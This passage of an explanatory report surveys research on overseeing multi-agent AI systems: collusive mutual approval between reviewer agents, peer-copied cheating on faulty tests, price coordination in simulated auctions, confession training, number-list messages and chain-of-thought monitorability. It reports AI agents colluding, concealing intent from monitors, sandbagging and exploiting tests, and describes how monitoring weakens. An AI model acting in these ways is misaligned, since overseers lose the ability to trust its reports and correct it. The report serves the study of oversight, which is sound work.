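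After each round, however, the agents learn whether their verdicts matched the quality of the work. Each match earns 10 points and the work is right 87% of the time, so accepting blindly earns an average of 8.7 points and following the rule earns 1.3. In the original study, both agents in a pair accepted unseen work at least once in 93.6% of games across ten models. On the task sequences Luo and colleagues used for evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 pairs accepted unseen work in 82% of rounds and Gemma 4 31B pairs in 14%.

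Luo and colleagues' figures show that an overseer would have learned essentially nothing about the quality of work from an untrained Qwen3.6-27B's approval. The model accepted 72.5% of the work it reviewed, and 10.5% of all its verdicts were acceptances of faulty work. About 86% of the work it accepted was therefore correct, compared with 87% of all work.

The team then trained the model on a different reward. Without the log, accepting lost a point and rejecting carried no penalty. With the log, a correct verdict earned a point and a wrong one lost a point. The share of rounds in which both agents accepted unseen work fell from 65% to 1%, while the agents' success on their own tasks hardly changed (87.0% and 86.5%). When the trained model received the complete log, it accepted the work 92% of the time, the same as before. It still rarely accepted unseen work when paired with an untrained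 partner, doing so in 8.5% of its verdicts.

Changing the incentive after a pair of agents has settled into mutual approval may not stop it. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) let pairs settle into mutual approval in a similar game, then told them that rewards had ended. Both agents still accepted unseen work in 56% of rounds with GPT-6-Luna, 97% with Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite and 100% with DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. Replacing one agent with a fresh copy stopped mutual approval when there was no reward, but when rewards continued, mutual approval often returned, even if the newcomer ran on a different model.

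Wiping both agents' memories stopped reviewers from approving everything, and so did removing the message limit, which let them read the full logs. When Cahyono planted faulty work in the condition without the limit, the agents that had been approving everything accepted it in only 2 of 135 cases. Cahyono also tried a 10-point penalty for each careless approval, which had no significant effect. Giving reviewers direct access to the evidence may therefore help an overseer more than penalising careless approvals.

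An agent can also be a poor witness to another agent's misconduct because it copies the misconduct. *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (2026) gave agents a chance to cheat on a task and varied what another agent said to them beforehand. Overall, 62.9% cheated when the other agent was silent, 66.2% after a message that favoured cheating and 55.7% after an honest message. The models differed widely. DeepSeek cheated 78% of the time when the other agent was silent, 98% after the message favouring cheating and 45% after the honest one. Two Claude models never cheated, while GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini nearly always did.

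Sumer Vaid of Harvard Business School found a larger effect in programming tasks that included a faulty automated test. Agents could report the fault but were told not to exploit it. According to Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #4* (2026), in one experiment 94% of agents broke this rule after seeing a colleague's shortcut accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only legitimate work. Claude Opus 5.5 identified the faulty test in all 84 trials in which it saw an accepted shortcut. In networks of 256 agents, warnings from agents that followed the rule limited the spread of cheating.

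The same can happen in real incidents. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and found that over 90% of 533 active agents joined their peers' misconduct, even though they recognised it as out of scope.

These results mostly concern whether agents join in, give approval or warn one another, which is only indirect evidence of whether they would report a colleague to an overseer. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes paying agents a bounty for reports that the overseer verifies. The bounty biases an agent towards accusing, which could usefully counter its colleagues' bias towards silence. But if a false report is not penalised, the agent does best to report everyone, and its reports carry no information. With a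 bounty of 10 and a penalty of 30 for a false accusation, an agent gains on average by reporting only if it is more than 75% sure the accusation is true. To apply the bounty and penalty, the overseer still has to find out which accusations are true.

### Rewarding an honest account separately

An agent usually has a reason to hide its failures, because admitting them lowers its reward. OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes a way to change that incentive. After a model answers, a system message prompts it to write a confession that lists the instructions the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any uncertainties. A separate reward model scores the confession only for honesty, and that score never affects the reward for the answer. A model that cheats can therefore keep any reward it got by cheating and get more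 for admitting it.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour. On average, the chance that the model broke its instructions and then did not confess was 4.4%. This is a share of all cases, so the share of violations that went unconfessed depends on how often the model broke its instructions. It would be about 9% if the model broke them in half of the cases, and 44% if it broke them in a tenth.

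The judge that scores confessions can make mistakes, so a model could in principle learn to deceive it. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, argue that honesty is usually easier. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating brings more reward on average. If the model then denies cheating in its confession, it might also fool the judge half the time. But it can easily show how it cheated, and if that convinces the judge more than half the time, admitting it is the better choice.

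One experiment supports this. A weak judge graded both the model's answers and its confessions in a task that required sentences of exact lengths. The model learned to fool the judge by writing false word counts after its sentences. During the same training, its confessions became more accurate and eventually reported nearly all of its failures.

The argument is weaker for misconduct that leaves no obvious trace. An overseer can easily check a confession that points to a specific fault, but checking a false claim that nothing went wrong can be as hard as checking the original work. A more capable model might also be better at predicting which denials an overseer would accept.

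OpenAI reports that nearly all the missed violations came from confusion, such as an ambiguous instruction or a mistake the model had not noticed. Asking several copies to confess may not help much, because the same instruction is likely to confuse them all. Barak and colleagues also found that results on a test of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately scores badly to avoid a consequence of doing well, appeared to decline after training. In most of these cases, an overseer would have learned from the model's confession that it gave wrong answers, but not that it did so to stay below the score that would prevent its deployment.

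Training a model to confess could also affect its other work. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that confession training changes the same weights that produce the answers, and proposes putting the honest reporter in a small set of added weights that is switched off while the model works. Luo and colleagues found a similar problem when they trained agents only on their reviewing. After four rounds, these agents succeeded on 80.8% of their own tasks, compared with 86.7% for agents whose training also rewarded that work.

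The separation applies only to the reward during training. If an operator replaces agents that confess or takes work away from them, an agent with a long-term goal again has something to lose by confessing. The overseer may have to act on what it learns, and the more its actions affect an agent's future, the less that agent's confession differs from an ordinary report.

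## What can an overseer learn from messages not addressed to it?

An overseer can often read text that agents did not write for it, such as their messages to one another, the private plans some systems require them to write, and the reasoning many models write out before they answer. The argument for trusting this text is that the agent was not trying to influence the overseer when it wrote it. For example, a coding agent that tells another agent that its own program is broken usually wants help fixing it, and lying would only delay the fix. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, language models also gave more weight to an answer they had spied than to advice.

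The argument works only if the writer has reason to be truthful with the intended reader. The bread seller addressed its claim about $2.30 to the buyer, and an overseer who believed it would have been as wrong as a buyer who did. The advantage also shrinks once the writer expects the overseer to read the message, because the overseer then becomes part of the audience.

### Speaking to two audiences at once

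Farrell and Gibbons (1989), in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences*, worked out how a second listener changes what a speaker will say. Suppose a coding agent knows whether its program works. A colleague will repair the program if it thinks the program is broken, and the overseer will release it if it thinks the program works. The agent gains 25 if the colleague makes the right choice, and 15 if the overseer releases the program, working or not. If the agent spoke to each of them privately, it would tell the colleague the truth but would always tell the overseer that the program works, so the overseer would learn nothing by asking.

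Now suppose the overseer and the colleague read the same message. If the program works, the agent does better with both readers by saying so. If the program is broken, the agent earns 25 by admitting it and 15 by denying it, so it tells the truth. Farrell and Gibbons call this one-sided discipline, because the colleague's presence keeps the agent honest with the overseer.

If the colleague's right choice is worth only 10 to the agent, the agent does better by denying the fault than by admitting it. It then says that the program works whether or not it does, and the colleague can no longer rely on the message either. Farrell and Gibbons call this subversion.

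| Value of the colleague's right choice | Payoff from admitting a fault | Payoff from denying it | What a shared message reveals |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25 | 15 | Whether the program works |
| 10 | 10 | 15 | Nothing |

In general, let v be the speaker's gain from telling one listener the truth instead of a lie, and let w be its gain from doing the same with the other listener. Public honesty is an equilibrium if v + w is at least zero in every state. For a broken program, v + w is 25 − 15 = 10 in the first row and 10 − 15 = −5 in the second.

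An overseer that secretly read the private messages would learn the truth in both cases. But it might reveal that it was reading them by acting on what it learned, for example by holding back only the programs that agents had privately called broken. In the second case, the agents would then stop telling each other the truth on that channel. Their work would suffer, and the overseer would learn nothing more.

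A speaker who would lie to each of two audiences in private can also become honest when addressing both at once. Farrell and Gibbons give the example of a firm that wants lenders to think its profits are high and its union to think they are low. A lie that helps with one audience hurts with the other, so a public statement may be credible. An agent might similarly exaggerate a task's difficulty to whoever sets its budget and understate it to whoever decides which agent gets the task. An overseer could make both read the same estimate.

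With two possible states, as here, a speaker who would be honest with each listener in private is also honest in public. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, found that with three states, however, talk can be informative in private but not in public.

Battaglini and Makarov (2010), in *Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, tested the theory on 48 Princeton students. The sender earned 25 in the discipline game, or 10 in the subversion game, if the first listener chose correctly, and 15 in either game if the second chose wrongly. In the mutual discipline game, the sender privately wanted one particular action from each listener, whatever the truth was, but in public earned 30 for telling the truth and 20 for lying. A truth rate of 50% means the sender is babbling, so the messages carry no information.

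| Game | Truthful messages to each listener in private | Truthful messages in public |
|---|---|---|
| One-sided discipline | 96% and 72% | 92% |
| Subversion | 97% and 72% | 80% |
| Mutual discipline | 43% and 63% | 94% |

The senders behaved broadly as the theory predicts, although they were more honest under subversion. The listeners did worse. In the discipline game, the listener in conflict with the sender acted on the message only 17% of the time, although 92% of the messages were true. Battaglini and Makarov suggest that these listeners considered their own conflict with the sender and overlooked the other listener. The conflict alone doesn't explain so much distrust, since listeners followed the same sender's messages 56% of the time when they were the only audience. Such mistakes tended to disappear with experience. An overseer could make the same mistake by dismissing everything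 an agent with conflicting interests writes, even when the agent stays honest because a colleague needs accurate information.

### Sellers that agree on prices

Agents can also inform one another in ways that harm outsiders. If sellers agree on a high price and keep to it, they all gain and buyers pay more. The agreement is cheap talk because each seller could still profit by undercutting the others, but an overseer may learn from the messages what the sellers are attempting.

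The forum post *An inquiry into emergent collusion in Large Language Models* describes simulated eight-round auctions in which language models acted as three buyers and three sellers. Each agent was instructed to maximise its profit and given an optional message channel, with no suggested use for it. Sellers proposed minimum prices and arranged to take turns at winning trades. One wrote, "Let's set all asks at 63 next cycle." OpenAI's o3 read the logs and rated how illegal the conduct was, out of 10. The share of games scoring 7 or more ranged from 19% for Grok 3 Beta to 75% for Grok 4. All the models date from 2025.

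These agents made no effort to hide what they were doing, so an overseer with the logs could easily have seen it. But the post doesn't compare prices with and without the channel, so it is evidence that the models tried to coordinate, not that buyers paid more. The judge also gave high scores to some deals in which a buyer and a seller agreed on a price between themselves, which is ordinary bargaining in many markets.

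*Evaluating LLM Agent Collusion in Double Auctions* (Agrawal, Teo and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed workshop paper, provides the missing comparison. Five buyers and five sellers traded metal in lots for 30 rounds. Each lot cost a seller $80 and was worth $100 to a buyer. The table shows results for sellers running on GPT-4.1. In the rows with pressure, the chief executive sent a message threatening to decommission agents that did not keep healthy profit margins.

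| Condition | Average trade price | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No messages between sellers | $87.71 | 86.18–89.69 |
| Messages | $90.52 | 88.06–92.87 |
| Messages, with an overseer reading them | $86.24 | 85.15–87.30 |
| Messages, with pressure for profit | $96.26 | 95.84–96.60 |
| Messages, with both | $96.16 | 95.65–96.55 |

Messages raised the average price by less than $3, and the two intervals overlap. Sellers who could talk also made less total profit on average, apparently because they held out for high prices and sold less. Agrawal and colleagues treat $90 as the competitive price and anything above it as a sign of collusion. But with five identical buyers and five identical sellers, any price from $80 to $100 would balance supply and demand, so a price of $91 is weak evidence of collusion. Cahyono abandoned a pilot of a similar auction because new agents had no competitive price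 to fall back to.

The sellers' private reasoning is clearer evidence of coordination than their prices. A second model scored each seller's reasoning for signs of coordination without seeing the messages, and the scores were significantly higher when sellers could talk to each other.

The condition with an overseer tests how agents behave when they expect their messages to be read. The prompt warned sellers that they would lose their trading licence if they colluded, and prices fell by about $4. But the experiment also limited sellers' messages to five characters once the overseer had caught them colluding, so the fall may be due as much to that limit as to the fear of being read. When sellers were under pressure to make a profit, the overseer made almost no difference to prices. One seller wrote in its message plan that it wanted to gauge the others' views "without signaling collusion or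 price fixing". A reader would learn more from that plan than from a message written to follow it.

Agents can coordinate without writing to one another. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), language-model sellers used their prices as signals. Prices were 36% above the competitive benchmark with three sellers, 11% with four and 3% with five. Coordination broke down when the rival was a simple learning algorithm that could not interpret the pattern. An overseer that read only messages would have missed the collusion, which the study looked for in the prices. An overseer reading the chat in Cahyono's experiments on mutual approval would also have found no explicit agreement, even though pairs of GPT-6-Luna agents came to accept each other's unseen work.

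### Messages made of numbers

Sometimes an overseer can read every message and still not know what it means. In the number experiments by Buscemi and colleagues, described earlier, the agents' lists of numbers had no agreed meaning. The team compared lists written as messages with ordinary messages, silence, computer-generated random numbers, and lists the agents wrote when asked for random numbers. The agents, each instructed to be either cooperative or selfish, played the Prisoner's Dilemma, the Stag Hunt, Snowdrift and Harmony.

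The effect on play depended on the model and the assigned personalities. The table compares conditions in one-shot Stag Hunts, where cooperating means hunting stag.

| Model | Pair | Cooperation with words | Cooperation in another condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | One cooperative, one selfish | 35% | 52% in silence |
| Mistral Large | One cooperative, one selfish | 27% | About 50% in most others |
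| DeepSeek-V3 | One cooperative, one selfish | 37% | 88% on average in all others |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Both selfish | 4% | 59% with numbers sent as messages |

Numbers sent as messages lowered cooperation in the mixed GPT-4o pairs as much as words did. In Snowdrift, neither numbers nor words had a discernible effect on GPT-4o, while personality had a large one. Mistral Large mostly acted in line with its assigned personality, regardless of the messages.

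Ten rounds of play did not produce a common pattern either. In the last round of the Prisoner's Dilemma, mixed GPT-4o pairs cooperated 53% of the time with words and 19% with numbers of any kind. Selfish DeepSeek pairs showed the opposite pattern, cooperating 18% of the time with words and 96% with numbers.

When agents sent lists of decimal numbers as messages in one-shot games, the five most common values made up 65% to 100% of all the values sent, and many of them came from the payoffs. In Snowdrift, a cooperative GPT-4o agent often sent a row of threes, the reward when both agents help, and its selfish partner replied with a row of fives, the reward for leaving the work to the other. A person who knows the payoffs can interpret these messages afterwards.

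But messages can be regular and affect play without containing a hidden code. In one-shot games, receivers' moves depended on supposedly random lists in 23 of 57 tests, about as often as they depended on numbers written as messages, so instructing the sender to communicate made no clear difference. The instruction did seem to matter over ten rounds, where the counts were 29 of 69 and 12 of 63.

In the January 2026 version of the study, which covered only GPT-4o, Buscemi and colleagues described the numbers as "covert communication". In the fuller October version, they conclude that the results do not establish a shared code. They also note that the prompt told the agents to send numbers, so it remains open whether agents would start doing so unprompted. They recommend that monitors look for unusual regularity in messages, because it appeared in all four models while the effects on play varied.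 An overseer could use regularity to decide which channels to examine, but not to determine what the agents intended.

### Plans and reasoning as evidence of intent

A private plan has no outside audience, and in the repeated games described earlier, such plans often predicted which announcements an agent would break. Written reasoning is also useful evidence when a model has to work through a hard task in text, because whatever it needs for the task should appear there, including steps towards misconduct.

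An overseer can learn from a model's written reasoning only under certain conditions, and *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) identifies five. The model must need to write out its reasoning to do complex tasks, the text must be in readable language, and it must match the computation that produced the answer. A monitor must also be able to detect harmful conduct from the text, and must do better with the text than it would by watching only the model's actions.

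A model has little need to write down something that affects only its last step. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) cites a benchmark, MonitorBench, in which a planted hint that mainly changed the final answer was less visible in models' reasoning than a condition that shaped the earlier steps. Deciding to lie could take as little reasoning as using the hint, but planning a long deception would usually take more.

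Two excerpts in Cahyono illustrate the difference between readable and reliable reasoning. The rule required agents to reject work if they had not received the complete log, and the agents had just read that rewards had ended. A Gemini agent noted that the log was incomplete, wrote that it was "torn", and accepted the work. A DeepSeek agent wrote that it should still follow the protocol, but also accepted the work. A monitor could have caught the Gemini agent from its reasoning alone, but would have had to check whether the complete log had arrived to catch the DeepSeek agent.

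Cahyono also tested which text kept the behaviour going by deleting parts of the agents' memories after rewards stopped without notice. Without their private reflections, pairs still approved each other's unseen work in 66%, 100% and 90% of episodes, depending on the model, compared with 78%, 100% and 100% with their memories intact. Deleting the past chat ended mutual approval between GPT-6-Luna agents and reduced it to 45% for Gemini, but left DeepSeek at 100%. An agent's reflections can therefore describe its conduct while having little effect on it. An overseer who controls the agents' memories can run this kind of test without assuming that what they write is true.

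Developers' disclosures suggest that models' reasoning is becoming harder to monitor. Davies and Bearman report that OpenAI found a "substantial decrease" in how well monitors could use the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, compared with earlier models. The model can also complete many more tasks without writing any reasoning. Google DeepMind described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its predecessors, though its reasoning was still legible and informative, and Anthropic has raised similar concerns about its most powerful models. These findings rest mainly on the developers' private tests, and none of the three companies reports on all five conditions.

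The reasoning that remains can still be useful. OpenAI has said that its reasoning monitor would probably have caught the July 2026 incident involving its agents if it had been running.

### What training does to written reasoning

Training can shape a model's reasoning to suit an overseer even if the model never expects anyone to read it. If a developer penalises certain content in the reasoning, training favours whatever text avoids the penalty. Davies and Bearman warn that this pushes models to hide bad intentions instead of changing their behaviour.

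For example, suppose an agent misbehaves in 10% of its runs and its reasoning mentions the misconduct in 80% of those, with no false alarms. Clean reasoning then lowers the chance of misconduct from 10% to

(0.1 × 0.2) / (0.1 × 0.2 + 0.9) = 2.2%.

If training cuts the mentions to 20% but leaves the conduct unchanged, the chance of misconduct after clean reasoning is 8.2%, so clean reasoning tells the overseer almost nothing. Alarms on a monitor's dashboard would still fall by three quarters. An open statement of bad intent would remain strong evidence, because an agent without that intent would have no reason to write one. The overseer mainly loses the ability to be reassured when no such statement appears.

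Reasoning can become less revealing even if nobody penalises its content. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) notes that training for brevity can remove details that a monitor needs but the task does not. The paper proposes rewarding reasoning for how much it reduces uncertainty about the model's output, beyond what the prompt already reveals, with most of the pressure on the least informative examples. The method uses no monitor feedback, so the model has no particular monitor to learn to evade. It substantially restored what monitors could learn from models that had been trained to be brief or trained directly against a monitor. Reasoning that predicts an output well could still omit the motive, so an overseer concerned with intent would have to test for that separately.

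How much an agent's reasoning reveals also depends on the prompt. *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training* (2026) examines a model trained to have more control over how it writes its reasoning. That model's reasoning revealed less than the original model's on several tests, although nobody had trained it to evade monitors. Asking the model to be transparent brought it back to about the original's level on a set of hard science questions and above that level on another test. An overseer should therefore measure how much an agent's reasoning reveals under the prompt the agent will run with, and repeat the measurement when the operator changes that prompt.
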